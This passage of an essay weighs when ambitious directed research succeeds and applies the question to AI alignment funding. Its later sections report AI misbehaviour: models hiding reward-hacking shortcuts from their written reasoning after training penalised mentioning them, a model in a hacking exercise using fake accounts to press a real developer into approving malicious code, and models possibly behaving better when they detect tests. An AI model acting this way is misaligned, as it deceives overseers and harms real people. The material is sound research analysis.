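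Kantor and Whalley's 2023 draft covers 86 urban counties and 19 industries from 1947 to 1992. In the American Economic Association's *Technological spillovers* (2025), an interview about the published results, Kantor says the companies that benefited grew by 35 to 50% relative to industries and counties without the head start. But the gains did not spread to other industries in the same county or to neighbouring counties. The companies hired more people and produced more without becoming much more productive, and the effects were not much larger by the early 1990s. Each dollar of spending raised local output by about 30 cents, compared with the 60 to 80 cents that Florida State University (2026), where Kantor works, gives as typical for government spending.

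Kantor thinks this is because Apollo mostly combined existing ideas and sped up their development. He expects more spillovers from programmes that advance fundamental knowledge. That explanation cannot fully account for the difference from OSRD, which also relied mainly on existing science. However, OSRD worked on a much wider range of problems, which gave it more chances to produce something with other uses. The two studies also measured different outcomes, since Gross and Sampat studied invention and Kantor and Whalley studied manufacturing.

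Both studies examine programmes that succeeded, so they don't show what a funder should expect from a failure. Apollo landed people on the Moon, and OSRD delivered radar and penicillin in time for use in the war. A programme that misses its objective may leave fewer finished products to adapt. Whalley advises judging a mission by how much people value completing it, rather than by general spillovers.

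### Why spillovers are hard to attribute

Issues in Science and Technology's *Are Moonshots Giant Leaps of Faith?* lists three things an economist would need in order to show that a moonshot paid off for society: a credible account of what would have happened without it, a good measure of the benefits, and evidence that the research caused them. All three are hard to get. Each large programme is also nearly unique, so there is no group of similar programmes to compare it with.

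Benefits that spread widely are especially easy to miss. A comparison between counties can show that a factory made its neighbours more productive, but it can't detect the effect of an idea that helped every county equally. The space race advanced integrated circuits and digital communications, which might have had that effect. Kantor and Whalley's study also leaves out NASA's spending at universities and its own research centres, and any benefits abroad or outside manufacturing. In their draft, they therefore describe their estimates of technological spillovers as probably too low.

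The estimates also depend heavily on method. In their 2023 draft, Kantor and Whalley calculated that a dollar of NASA contracts raised local output by $1.60, more than five times the figure they now give. Their comparison with other spending changed much less. They first found that Apollo did about as much for local economies as ordinary government spending, and in the published version they found that it did less. Older work has similar problems. In 1977 Edwin Mansfield and colleagues estimated that innovations in a small sample of industries had a median return of 56% to society and 25% to the companies that made them. The results depended on assumptions such as how soon a competitor would have produced the same thing, and Mansfield urged considerable caution.

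A large programme can also have unwanted side effects, which a funder should subtract from B. Congress doubled the budget of the National Institutes of Health between 1998 and 2003 and then let it stagnate. Laboratories had hired many young researchers, so competition for grants increased and the share of applications that succeeded fell from 30% to 12%. Many of the researchers spent years in badly paid temporary posts. *Issues in Science and Technology* warns that scientists in this position may avoid ambitious questions, which would defeat the purpose of the extra money.

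### How much credit a programme deserves

People who defend failed programmes mention the best byproducts, such as computability theory, but few programmes leave anything comparable. ICOT's software, for example, now interests mainly specialists. Suppose one failed programme in ten leaves byproducts worth 100 units and the other nine leave 5 each. The average is 14.5, but a funder who remembers only the famous case will expect 100.

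Some byproducts would also have arrived without the programme. Howard Temin found the enzyme reverse transcriptase on an ordinary research grant. At most, the virus programme brought some discoveries forward. If a technique is worth 3 units a year, and someone else would have found it five years later, the programme's contribution is 15 units, however many decades people go on using it. Similarly, NASA counted magnetic resonance imaging as a spin-off because it took part in developing the technology, but that does not show how much later hospitals would have had scanners without the space programme.

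A funder who mainly wants the byproducts can often pay for them directly. ARIA in effect did this when it moved money from other parts of its Safeguarded AI programme into verification tools. If the tools were always the main benefit, funding them directly was the better use of the money.

### Questions that only a hard goal raises

The usual reply is that a funder can buy only what somebody can describe in advance. A sponsor in the 1920s could not have ordered computability theory, because mathematicians had no exact definition of a mechanical method and could mostly manage without one. They could show that a method existed by producing it, but to prove that none existed they had to define exactly what would count as one. Church and Turing needed that definition only because Hilbert's school had asked for a procedure that worked for every formula of first-order logic. A more modest aim,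 such as procedures for a few useful kinds of formula, would not have required it.

This is a good argument for some programmes. Someone looking for a complete solution to alignment has to ask what a guarantee about a superintelligence would consist of, which someone correcting a chatbot's faults can ignore. But a goal can be hard without raising deep questions. Apollo was extremely difficult, yet according to Kantor, it added little to fundamental knowledge.

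Vannevar Bush's argument for undirected research is relevant here. Scientists who choose their own subjects also come across unexpected questions, so a funder who wants surprises should compare the ambitious programme with undirected research as well as with direct spending. Nobody can put a value on discoveries that can't yet be described, so an argument that relies on them is hard to refute, but almost any programme could use it.

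### Learning from human feedback

The byproducts discussed so far were at worst worthless. In AI, a useful result can also do harm if it speeds up the development of dangerous systems, so B, the value of the byproducts, may be negative. The standard example is learning from human feedback, a method of training AI on people's judgements of its behaviour. Alignment researchers did much to develop it, and it became central to commercial chatbots.

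Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, started from the problem that many goals are hard to write down. It is not clear, for instance, what formula would reward a robot for scrambling an egg properly. A crude formula may produce a robot that scores well without doing what anyone wanted. Their method avoids the formula:

1. The AI attempts the task.
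2. A person watches pairs of short clips of its behaviour and picks the better clip in each pair.
3. A second neural network, the reward model, learns to give scores that predict the person's choices.
4. The AI trains to earn high scores from the reward model, and the cycle repeats.

If the reward model gives clip A a total score of a and clip B a total of b, the predicted chance that the person prefers A is

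eᵃ ÷ (eᵃ + eᵇ)

If two options have scores of 2 and 1, the predicted chance that a person will choose the first is 73%. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the person's choices as well as possible. People had to judge less than 1% of the AI's behaviour, and about an hour of their time was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

Christiano and colleagues said openly that they hoped both to reduce the risk that an AI's objectives would differ from people's values and to extend what machine learning could do. Both hopes came true within a few years. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI's alignment team applied the method to GPT-3, the company's large language model. About 40 contractors wrote examples of good answers and ranked the model's own. People then preferred the answers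 of a model trained this way with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

The method also took little computing power. For the full-sized model, the feedback stage used less than 2% of what GPT-3's original training had needed. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that aligning existing models was a better investment than building larger ones, at least for the kind of work OpenAI's customers wanted. Later that year OpenAI (2022) released ChatGPT, which it had trained with the same methods and slightly different data.

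### A benefit or a harm?

On the favourable reading, this is what alignment research is supposed to produce. The trained models followed instructions better than GPT-3 and, in tasks such as summarising a text, made things up about half as often (21% of the time instead of 41%). Companies will use a safety method that costs little and makes a product better. Ouyang and colleagues also saw the method as a building block for supervising more capable AI, for example through debate. They acknowledged that the models would usually follow harmful instructions too.

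The unfavourable reading is that safety researchers removed an obstacle to selling chatbots and so helped start a race. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, made this case to Paul Christiano, first author of the 2017 paper, soon after ChatGPT came out. In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Habryka compared ChatGPT's effect to about $10 billion of extra investment in making AI more capable, and credited human feedback with at least half the chatbot's impact. He guessed that ChatGPT had brought artificial general intelligence forward by 8 to 16 weeks. He worried even more that it had drawn Microsoft and Google into a race, which would make AI harder to regulate.

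Christiano guessed one to four weeks. He thought ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it only on examples of good conversations, and that other researchers would eventually have adopted human feedback. Habryka later cited the bad behaviour of Microsoft's Bing chatbot as evidence that the alternatives were not good enough to sell, but this evidence depended on someone else's guess about how Microsoft had trained the chatbot.

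These numbers are rough estimates of the effect of releasing ChatGPT, not of inventing the training method. Christiano is probably right that someone else would have developed training from human feedback anyway. The 2017 paper cites a long line of earlier work on the same idea, and the commercial reward for making it work was large. But if that excuses safety researchers for the harm, it also reduces the credit they can claim for the method's benefits.

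The remaining effect of the work is that human feedback methods arrived earlier, which Christiano concedes was less useful for safety than he had hoped. He had expected more advanced methods such as debate to start working on fairly small models, but they needed models about a hundred times larger. Researchers could therefore have waited for others to develop human feedback methods and worked on something else in the meantime. He calls this the most compelling argument against the work having had much impact.

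Harm of this kind can weaken or strengthen the case for an ambitious programme. In the earlier example, suppose the byproducts also do 20 units of damage. B falls from 15 to −5, and the break-even chance of success rises from 1.5% to 3.5%. But direct spending can do the same kind of damage. Human feedback itself came from researchers who, as Ouyang and colleagues put it, were improving current systems instead of focusing on ones that did not yet exist. If direct spending does equal damage, D falls from 30 to 10 and the break-even chance returns to 1.5%. Work on current models is probably more likely than abstract theory to give companies something they can sell immediately, so in some cases the potential for harm favours the more ambitious programme.

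A research group can try to limit the harm by keeping its results private, as MIRI did with the research it began in 2017. But secrecy also reduces the benefit of any byproducts, because other researchers cannot use results they haven't seen.

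## When directed research has worked

Byproducts alone seldom justify a programme, so a funder also needs some idea of when directed research is likely to reach its objective. In the 1960s two American agencies studied this question by tracing the research behind many inventions, and they reached almost opposite conclusions.

### Hindsight and TRACES

The US Department of Defense started Project Hindsight to find out what it was getting for its research money. Teams of scientists and engineers examined 20 military systems, including missiles, torpedoes, a cargo plane and a navigation satellite. The method, as the Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering's *Project HINDSIGHT* (1969) describes it, had three steps:

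1. Compare each system with an older one that did roughly the same job, and list the parts that relied on newer science or technology.
2. Trace each part back to the events that made it possible. An event was a new idea together with the work in which people first tested it.
3. Record who did the work, who paid for it and why.

The teams spent about three months on each system and did not look for events before 1945. They described 710 events, perhaps a third to a half of what a more thorough search would have found. In 61% of them, the researchers were trying to meet the needs of a particular system. Undirected science accounted for 0.3%, or about two of the 710.

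The National Science Foundation, which pays for a lot of undirected research, sponsored *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science (TRACES)* (1968). The study covers the history of the contraceptive pill, the video recorder, the electron microscope, magnetic ferrites (materials used in early computer memory) and matrix isolation (a way of trapping unstable molecules in a frozen gas). Its history of ferrites starts with work on crystals in 1895 and ends in the early 1950s, when computer makers first used ferrites. The researchers classed about 70% of all the events they found as non-mission research, meaning research without a particular application in mind.

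| | Hindsight | TRACES |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | Department of Defense | National Science Foundation |
| Subjects | 20 military systems, mostly improvements on earlier ones | 5 civilian innovations |
| Earliest research counted | 1945 | 1850s |
| Events from undirected research | 0.3% | About 70% |

### Why the answers differ

The usual explanation is the time horizon. Hindsight found that basic research aimed at a specific problem took about nine years to reach a weapon, while some undirected research took 20 years or more. A study of post-war weapons that looks back only to 1945 will miss much of the slower research. In TRACES, 70% of the non-mission events happened more than 20 years before the innovation, compared with 38% of the mission-oriented ones.

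These figures allow a rough check of how much the time horizon matters. Of every 100 TRACES events, 70 were non-mission research, and for simplicity the other 30 can be treated as mission-oriented. Excluding events more than 20 years old leaves 21 non-mission events and about 19 others, so the non-mission share falls from 70% to 53%. That is a big drop, but 53% is still far above 0.3%.

The rest of the gap must come from other differences. Zachary Pirtle and Jared Moore, who compared the studies in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2019), point out that Hindsight studied upgrades, while TRACES studied new inventions. A new version of a missile uses mostly the same science as the old one. They suspect that a repeat of Hindsight 50 years later would have found the same thing, because basic science adds little to a system once the first version exists.

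The two studies also counted events differently. Hindsight's definition of an event favoured ideas that somebody had put to use, while each TRACES team classified its own events without a detailed common standard. Both studies gave every event the same weight, so Hindsight counted the transistor once, the same as a minor improvement to a torpedo. Each study's findings also suited its sponsor's budget.

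The findings are easier to reconcile than the percentages suggest, because undirected research often supplied general knowledge decades before directed research turned it into equipment. The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering likewise remarked that people who knew no wave mechanics could hardly have invented the transistor. Neither study shows how often directed research succeeds, because both started from things that worked and traced their origins.

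Some of Hindsight's less famous findings are more useful for planning a programme. Officials were assured before development of the Lance missile began that the necessary science and technology was already in hand, but 41% of the events the team traced happened after development had started. Engineers had extrapolated from experience and been too optimistic.

Hindsight also examined a sample of important scientific ideas that came from outside the recognised experts. The researchers' peers had disagreed strongly about the merit of their approaches, and the researchers had left their groups and found money elsewhere. Hindsight concluded that every field needs more than one source of funding.

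### The Moon and the ghetto

In 1977 the economist Richard Nelson asked in *The Moon and the Ghetto* why a country that could land people on the Moon could not provide safety, health and good schools for much of its population. According to *Can a Moonshot Fix Poverty After All?* in Issues in Science and Technology, a large part of his answer was that nobody had strong know-how for such complex problems, and that such know-how was hard to develop. In *The Moon and the Ghetto revisited*, Nelson (2011) contrasts the great advances against disease with the very small advances in how people educate children.

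Nelson and Daniel Sarewitz had already turned this contrast into three rules for when research can solve a social problem, which ASU News' *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes* summarises:

- The technology must contain most of what makes the solution work. A vaccine protects a child even in a badly run health system, but a reading method depends on the teacher, the school and the child.
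- People must be able to judge the results by fairly uncontroversial criteria.
- Research should improve a standard technique that already exists.

Vaccines meet all three rules. The first vaccine came from trial and error guided by folk wisdom, long before anyone understood immunity, so a working technique can sometimes make up for the lack of a theory. Where the rules do not hold, Sarewitz thinks sponsors should present a programme as a search for fundamental knowledge that can succeed only in the long term and has a significant chance of failing.

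Mowery had earlier criticised the Manhattan Project as a model for climate research. Foray, Mowery and Nelson (2012), in *Public R&D and social challenges*, extend that criticism to Apollo and to other social problems. In both programmes, the agency that paid for the technology also used it. Both aimed at one technical capability and ended once they had it, whereas most social problems need decades of improvement in many technologies. The bomb and the lunar lander did not have to compete with products already in use and the powerful industries behind them. The government supplied all the money for both programmes, while work on climate change also depends on private investment.

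Foray and colleagues think a mission programme can be very valuable if its design fits the problem, and they draw lessons from research in defence, farming, health and energy. Because nobody can predict which technologies will be best, they want public programmes to encourage diversity and competition, with a central body that sets broad priorities and checks progress. They also want stable funding, which American energy research has often lacked. In their view, users should advise on a programme but not control it, since established firms tend to steer the money towards small improvements in what they already sell.

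Most of these objections concern what happens after something has been invented. They explain why a new kind of power station might fail to replace the old ones, but they would not have helped anyone in 1971 predict whether biologists could find a cure for cancer.

### A clear goal and a clear route

The Federation of American Scientists held an event on what makes moonshots succeed. *The Science of Moonshots* (Mohsin, 2026) draws the main lesson that a programme needs both a clear "what" and a clear "how". The Human Brain Project had only the "what", which was to simulate the whole human brain on a computer. It spent €1 billion over ten years and ended in 2023 without doing so, though it did advance neuroscience. Critics had said from the start that the necessary technology did not exist and was not close.

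Mohsin's example of a success, the Human Genome Project, complicates the rule. When the project began in 1990, scientists couldn't have read the whole genome with existing methods either, and many criticised the project for that reason. Its leaders therefore paid first for better ways of reading DNA. The difference seems to be that scientists could already read short stretches of DNA, slowly and at great expense, whereas nobody had a small, working simulation of a human brain to scale up. The genome project needed to make a working technique faster and cheaper, which is the situation Sarewitz and Nelson's third rule describes.

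Mohsin also considers leadership very important. The Genome Project lost its first director in 1992 and waited almost a year for the next, but kept going because its goals were clear and two government agencies shared responsibility for it. Strategic Computing coped much worse when its leaders left. These lessons come from discussions among invited experts, and Mohsin acknowledges there is little evidence on moonshots specifically.

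### Do ambitious goals mislead?

The computer scientists Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman make a more radical criticism in *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* (2015). They think that trying to get closer to a sufficiently ambitious goal usually leads people the wrong way. The idea came from their experiments with evolutionary algorithms, programs that make random changes to a population of candidate solutions and keep the better ones.

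In a 2011 paper they evolved small neural networks to steer a simulated robot through a maze. They compared two ways of choosing which networks to keep:

1. Objective search kept the networks whose robots finished nearest to the exit.
2. Novelty search ignored the exit. It kept the networks whose robots finished in unusual places, measured by the average distance to the nearest places where other robots had finished. If the three nearest were 2, 3 and 7 units away, the score would be 4.

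On the harder of two mazes, objective search found the exit in 3 of 40 runs and novelty search found it in 39. The maze had dead ends close to the exit, and the correct route began by leading away from the exit. Objective search therefore drove the robots into the dead ends and kept them there. Novelty search rewarded robots only for going somewhere new, so they had soon explored the dead ends and had to try the rest of the maze.

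Stanley had seen something similar on Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked from a set of random variations. He once bred a picture of an alien's face into a convincing car without intending to. When he and Brian Woolley later gave an algorithm some of the site's pictures as targets, it usually failed to reproduce the more complex ones, even with many more generations than the visitors had needed.

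Stanley and Lehman conclude that the steps towards a great invention seldom resemble it. The first electronic computers used vacuum tubes, which engineers had developed for radio and telephones. A 19th-century funder who supported only work that looked like progress towards a computer would have ignored the tubes. Stanley and Lehman therefore want funders to support work because it is interesting and new. They make an exception for modest goals, where people can already see the steps.

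Their own results limit the claim. When they removed part of the maze's outer wall, novelty search almost always failed too, because the robots could keep finding new places outside forever. Much of the later work in the field combines the two methods. For example, MAP-Elites, an algorithm by Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune, looks for many different kinds of solution but keeps only the best example of each.

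One can also blame the measure of progress instead of the goal. The straight-line distance to the exit is a bad guide to progress in a maze, but the length of the remaining route would be a good one. Stanley and Lehman can reply that nobody knows the remaining route to an ambitious goal. That was true of machine intelligence in 1983, when DARPA's planners pursued computing speed much as the robots pursued the exit. It was less true of fusion, where physicists knew from Lawson's calculation which quantities had to rise. Stanley and Lehman's warning is therefore strongest where researchers have no theory of what progress looks like.

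Novelty search is also little help to a sponsor who needs one particular result. It finds the exit of a small maze only by exploring nearly all of it, and science is too large to explore that way.

### Knowledge that nobody has yet

In *Grand Challenges, Pasteur's Quadrant, and the Knowledge Problem*, the management scholar Nicolai Foss reaches a similar conclusion from economics. Friedrich Hayek argued that no central planner can run an economy well, because the necessary knowledge is scattered among millions of people and much of it is hard to put into words. Michael Polanyi similarly thought that science advanced best when many researchers chose problems by their own judgement. Foss adds that in science much of the knowledge a planner would need does not exist yet. A government may know that climate change is important without knowing which discoveries will help stop it.

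Foss regards Apollo as an engineering project with a single customer and an obvious test of success, so it provides little evidence about whether anyone can direct discovery. He also points out that Stokes's account of Pasteur does not show that officials can pick the practical problems that will inspire great science. Directed programmes also have a hidden downside, since nobody sees the discoveries the same scientists would have made if left alone.

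This is a good argument against planning research in detail, but a weaker one against setting a goal and letting researchers decide how to reach it, as OSRD's wartime contracts did. The Manhattan Project's leaders also directed researchers to work out how to compress a ball of plutonium evenly, which nobody then knew how to do, and the researchers succeeded in about a year.

Foss cites quantum mechanics, molecular genetics and information theory as advances that nobody made for the sake of their later uses. But he has picked famous successes, which is what he criticises the supporters of missions for doing. Hindsight also casts some doubt on information theory as an example. Most of the work behind it was independent of any particular weapon, but the people guiding it knew in detail what problems engineers faced. Foss doesn't want to abolish practical research, but he wants a mixture in which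 missions don't crowd out everything else.

### Six conditions

The case histories and these criticisms suggest six conditions under which directed research is more likely to reach its objective:

1. A known principle: theory or a working example shows that the objective is possible and roughly what it requires.
2. A sound progress signal: researchers can tell whether they are getting closer.
3. A testable end state: people can agree on whether the programme has succeeded.
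4. Parallel routes: the programme supports several approaches that do not all rest on the same assumption.
5. Funder as user: the sponsor will use the result and does not have to persuade others to adopt it.
6. Freedom to change course: managers can drop a failing approach and move the money.

The table rates the six historical cases against the objectives their planners first announced. DARPA has two rows because its programmes differed so much.

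| | Known principle | Progress signal | Testable end | Parallel routes | Funder as user | Freedom to change | Reached objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| DARPA: HACMS | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| DARPA: Strategic Computing | No | No | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | No |
| War on Cancer | No | No | Partly | Yes | No | Partly | No |
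| Fusion energy | Mostly | Mostly | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | Not yet |
| Hilbert's program | No | No | Yes | Partly | No sponsor | Yes | No |
| Fifth Generation | No | No | Partly | No | No | Partly | No |

Some of these ratings are debatable. Physicists knew fusion was possible, but not why their machines leaked so much heat. The War on Cancer supported many approaches, although its virus programme depended on one idea. HACMS mainly gave its teams different parts of one system, so it gets only "partly" for parallel routes.

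The first two conditions, a known principle and a sound progress signal, fit the results best. The two successes met both, and four of the five other programmes met neither. But every programme in the table met either both or neither, so the table cannot show which condition matters more. The two probably occur together because researchers with a good theory know what to measure.

Fusion does not fit this list of conditions well. It meets the first four at least in large part, yet more than 70 years of research have not produced a power station. Long underfunding and the difficulty of the engineering, neither of which is on the list, explain this at least as well as the fifth condition does. Governments paid for the research and electricity companies would have to want the plants, but no company has yet had a working fusion plant to turn down.

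The fifth condition also has exceptions outside the table. Charitable foundations paid for much of the research behind the green revolution, which greatly increased wheat and rice harvests in developing countries, but the users were farmers. A funder that isn't the user can succeed if the users want what it produces. Strategic Computing had the armed forces as its customer and changed course constantly, but neither made up for the missing science. No condition on the list could have helped Hilbert, because his objective was impossible.

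The seven programmes in the table are too few to establish six conditions for success. If each condition is marked yes or no, there are 64 possible combinations, and the table covers at most seven. A condition could also match the results by chance. If someone invents a condition unrelated to success and rates each programme by tossing a coin, the chance that the ratings match all seven results is 1 in 128. But a historian who considers 50 such conditions has about a one-in-three chance of finding at least one perfect match.

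In practice the danger is greater, because the conditions come partly from the same cases the table tests them on, and whoever fills it in already knows how each programme ended. A measure of progress is easy to call unsound once a programme has failed, but Hilbert's colleagues thought in 1928 that theirs was sound. The rows are also not fully independent, since Strategic Computing and the Fifth Generation project tried to solve similar problems in the same decade.

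Issues in Science and Technology says that whether moonshots pay off has received surprisingly little attention. A much better test would take several hundred ordinary programmes, have people who don't know the results rate the conditions using the original proposals, and compare the ratings with what happened. DARPA's files could probably supply enough programmes.

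## Whether alignment meets those conditions

People can still check most of what today's AI systems do, and for those systems alignment meets several of the six conditions for directed research. It meets few of them so far for superintelligence. Much of the disagreement about funding is therefore about how far success with current models will carry over to more capable ones.

### A known principle

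Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, drew a scale that alignment researchers often use to discuss how hard alignment is. It has five levels: trivial, steam engine, Apollo, P versus NP, and impossible. Inventors improved steam engines by trial and error long before physicists understood heat. Apollo needed an enormous organised effort, but its engineers already understood the physics. P versus NP asks whether every problem whose answers are easy to check is also easy to solve, and it has been open since the early 1970s.

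The scale measures more than the amount of work. Far more people worked on Apollo than have ever worked on P versus NP, which remains open because nobody has had the right idea. Money stops helping much somewhere between those two levels.

Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, thinks most current language models are pretty well aligned. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) he still considers Apollo-level difficulty very possible, though he is somewhat sceptical of P versus NP. If developers only had to train away faults they can easily detect, he would put alignment at the steam-engine level or below. But he thinks the things that would make it hard have mostly not happened yet:

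- **Work that people cannot check.** A reviewer can still read a record of what a model did and judge it, so developers know which behaviour to correct. They will lose this when models do things too complex for reviewers to understand.
- **Well-hidden motives.** The misaligned models that researchers have found so far were easy to catch, partly because they wrote down their bad intentions while reasoning. More capable ones may hide them better.
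- **Long-term goals.** Companies have done little training on tasks like running a business for months. Such training would reward a model for gaining money and influence. It could also produce a model that behaves well only to stop developers from changing its goals. In early 2024 Hubinger gave this a 20 to 25% chance of being catastrophic, and it still worries him most.

He has also lowered his estimate of the chance of catastrophe from models that become misaligned just by learning to predict text, from 5–10% to 1–5%.

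Some researchers are more optimistic. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, Adrià Garriga-Alonso left a job in AI safety because he saw no point in more speculative alignment work. He argues that models trained on human writing come to understand human values fairly well without being taught them separately. This is real progress, since leading researchers were still debating seven years ago whether AI could ever do it. But a model can understand people's values without acting on them, and researchers have little theory to predict when a model will act on the values it understands.

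Anthropic found that models which learned to cheat on programming tasks also became misaligned in other ways, such as sabotaging research. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes an attempt to repeat this with openly available models. These models consistently learned to cheat, but the wider misalignment appeared in only some of the tests. A good theory would have predicted which tests would show it. The AI safety group Apollo Research has proposed a way to measure how training makes a trait more or less common, but notes in *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) that qualitative arguments still dominate the subject.

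Michael Dickens, who writes about AI risk, replies to Hubinger that alignment could go fatally wrong even if it is only as hard as building the steam engine. Thomas Savery patented a steam pump in 1698, but the first steam-powered vehicle was not built until 1769. Its inventor, Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot, left out brakes, which no earlier steam device had needed, and reportedly drove it into a wall. Dickens asks readers to imagine building that vehicle in 1765, knowing that any mistake would kill them. Developers of superintelligence could be in the same position if their methods stop working and they get no chance to adjust them. They might also skip fairly easy safety work because they fear a competitor. Dickens guesses that misaligned AI would have a 10% chance of causing human extinction even if alignment is easy and today's methods carry over to superintelligence.

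That number is only a guess, but his main point is sound. Olah's scale measures how hard a problem is, not how many attempts people will get. Hubinger's reasons also fit Apollo imperfectly, because NASA's engineers could always tell whether a rocket had worked, whereas he expects alignment researchers to lose that ability.

### A progress signal

Cancer research has clinical trials, a check that alignment lacks. Doctors give some patients a new drug and others the standard treatment, then compare the results. They can find out whether the drug works even if they are completely wrong about how it works. Trials cannot show how far away a general cure is, but they do identify useless drugs, so even wasteful spending can produce some good treatments.

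Nobody can run such a trial on a superintelligence that does not exist yet. Some alignment researchers therefore fear that large amounts of public money would fund a lot of work that only looks useful, and that the people doing that work would then set the field's standards and judge the next round of grants. Others answer that machine learning still makes progress despite its size and extensive public funding, and that many alignment experiments also give clear results. The critics reply that clear results mostly concern faults people can already see, which are probably not the most dangerous ones.

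Google published a good example of a misleading signal in October 2026. Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of reward hacking, which means getting a high score by a shortcut instead of doing the task as intended. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the written reasoning too. The details are in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which Cheng quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026). The run was small and did not contribute to any released model.

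During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less common in the reasoning. Anyone who relied on that measure would have thought the problem was going away. But features of the answers that suggest a shortcut became 26% more common, and the share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts in its first 1,000 answers, and that shortcuts increased by the same 26%:

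| Per 1,000 answers | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts | 100 | 126 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |

On these assumptions, hidden shortcuts roughly quadrupled. In a similar run where the grader couldn't see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. This suggests that the penalty taught the model to stop mentioning them.

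Anthropic has accidentally trained against its models' written reasoning, or chain of thought (CoT), more than once. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* argues that such accidents give a misleading picture of how well aligned current models are, though it adds that Anthropic does not rely much on written reasoning when it assesses risk.

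Tests of behaviour can mislead too. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network with internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. In one case it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about why. The cause may be better training, or the newer models may have detected more often that they were being tested.

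There is also evidence of progress. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., May 2026) used older Claude models to test which kinds of training carry over to new situations. The researchers trained one model to advise people on ethical dilemmas. It then almost never misbehaved in a test that placed it in fictional dilemmas of its own, although the training looked quite different from the test. Other models improved after training on stories about well-behaved AIs or on documents explaining how Claude should act and why. When the researchers trained a model on cases that closely resembled the test, its test score improved but its results in separate audits did not.

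This is encouraging because the researchers could tell whether a model had lastingly improved or had just learned the test. But that depended on their being able to recognise bad behaviour in the audits.

Hubinger's main answer to the missing trial is "model organisms", models that researchers deliberately make misaligned to study them. The researchers know what is wrong with each one, so they can measure how often an audit finds it. If an audit caught all 50 planted faults, they could be 95% confident that it would miss fewer than 6% of similar ones. But a superintelligence might hide its goals in ways nobody thought to test, and the estimate would not cover those.

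He also wants more research on reading what happens inside a model. A more capable model may be better at pretending during a test, but he sees no clear reason why it would get better at not thinking about the pretence.

### What METR concluded

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) put the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment at "low" in August, up from "very low" in February. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), of the evaluation group METR, examined that part of the report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk, but they based this mainly on the limits of what the models could do, and much less on the company's safeguards or alignment training.

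So the risk could be low even if alignment research had made little progress, and this reassurance will weaken as models become more capable. Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would conclude. Their review was fairly brief and used only the internal version of the report, so it is better evidence about the quality of Anthropic's argument than about the models.

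### A testable end state

Anyone could see that Apollo had succeeded once astronauts had landed on the Moon and returned. A disaster would prove that an alignment programme had failed, but years without one would not prove success, because a misaligned AI might be waiting until it was powerful enough to act.

Some partial goals are testable. A team could show that a gatekeeper like the one ARIA planned controls a power grid within its agreed limits, or prove a theorem about a training method. But work on the full problem will most likely end with an argument that a particular system is safe. Anthropic's risk assessment already has this form. It defends a series of claims, such as that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities. The Superalignment team's standard for success similarly required evidence that would convince other experts.

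An argument like this needs judges who can see the evidence and are free to reject it. METR assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, and its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that, before publication, the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers. That is a reasonable commercial concern, but the removal means outsiders have to trust METR's judgement.

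Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, doubts that they should. Some of METR's staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies, and Anthropic can take back any power METR has over it. But Anthropic promised in September 2026 to give outside evaluators access much like an employee's, including to its training methods. This should improve the evidence, but it gives the evaluators no authority.

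Anthropic has not set a public end state for alignment either. Cheng points out that its published list of high-priority safety goals includes no alignment goals.

### Parallel routes

Alignment does fairly well on this condition. The Alignment Project and Resolution together support dozens of approaches, from economics to learning theory, and AI companies have their own teams. Hubinger names nine directions he thinks are needed.

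These routes are less independent than they look. Most assume that superintelligence will be a neural network trained much like today's. Many plans also depend on AI doing a large share of the research, which requires AI that people can trust. Several of Hubinger's directions are parts of one plan, unlike the Manhattan Project's rival ways of making fissile material, any one of which might have been enough. He suspects the best evidence for a training method will come from trying it on model organisms. If model organisms are a poor guide to superintelligence, that will weaken several of his directions at once.

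### A funder who will use the result

Philanthropists do not train the most advanced models, so the research they pay for makes superintelligence safer only if developers adopt it. Developers readily adopted training on human feedback, but they have less reason to adopt a method that makes a model slower, more expensive or less capable, especially if their competitors don't.

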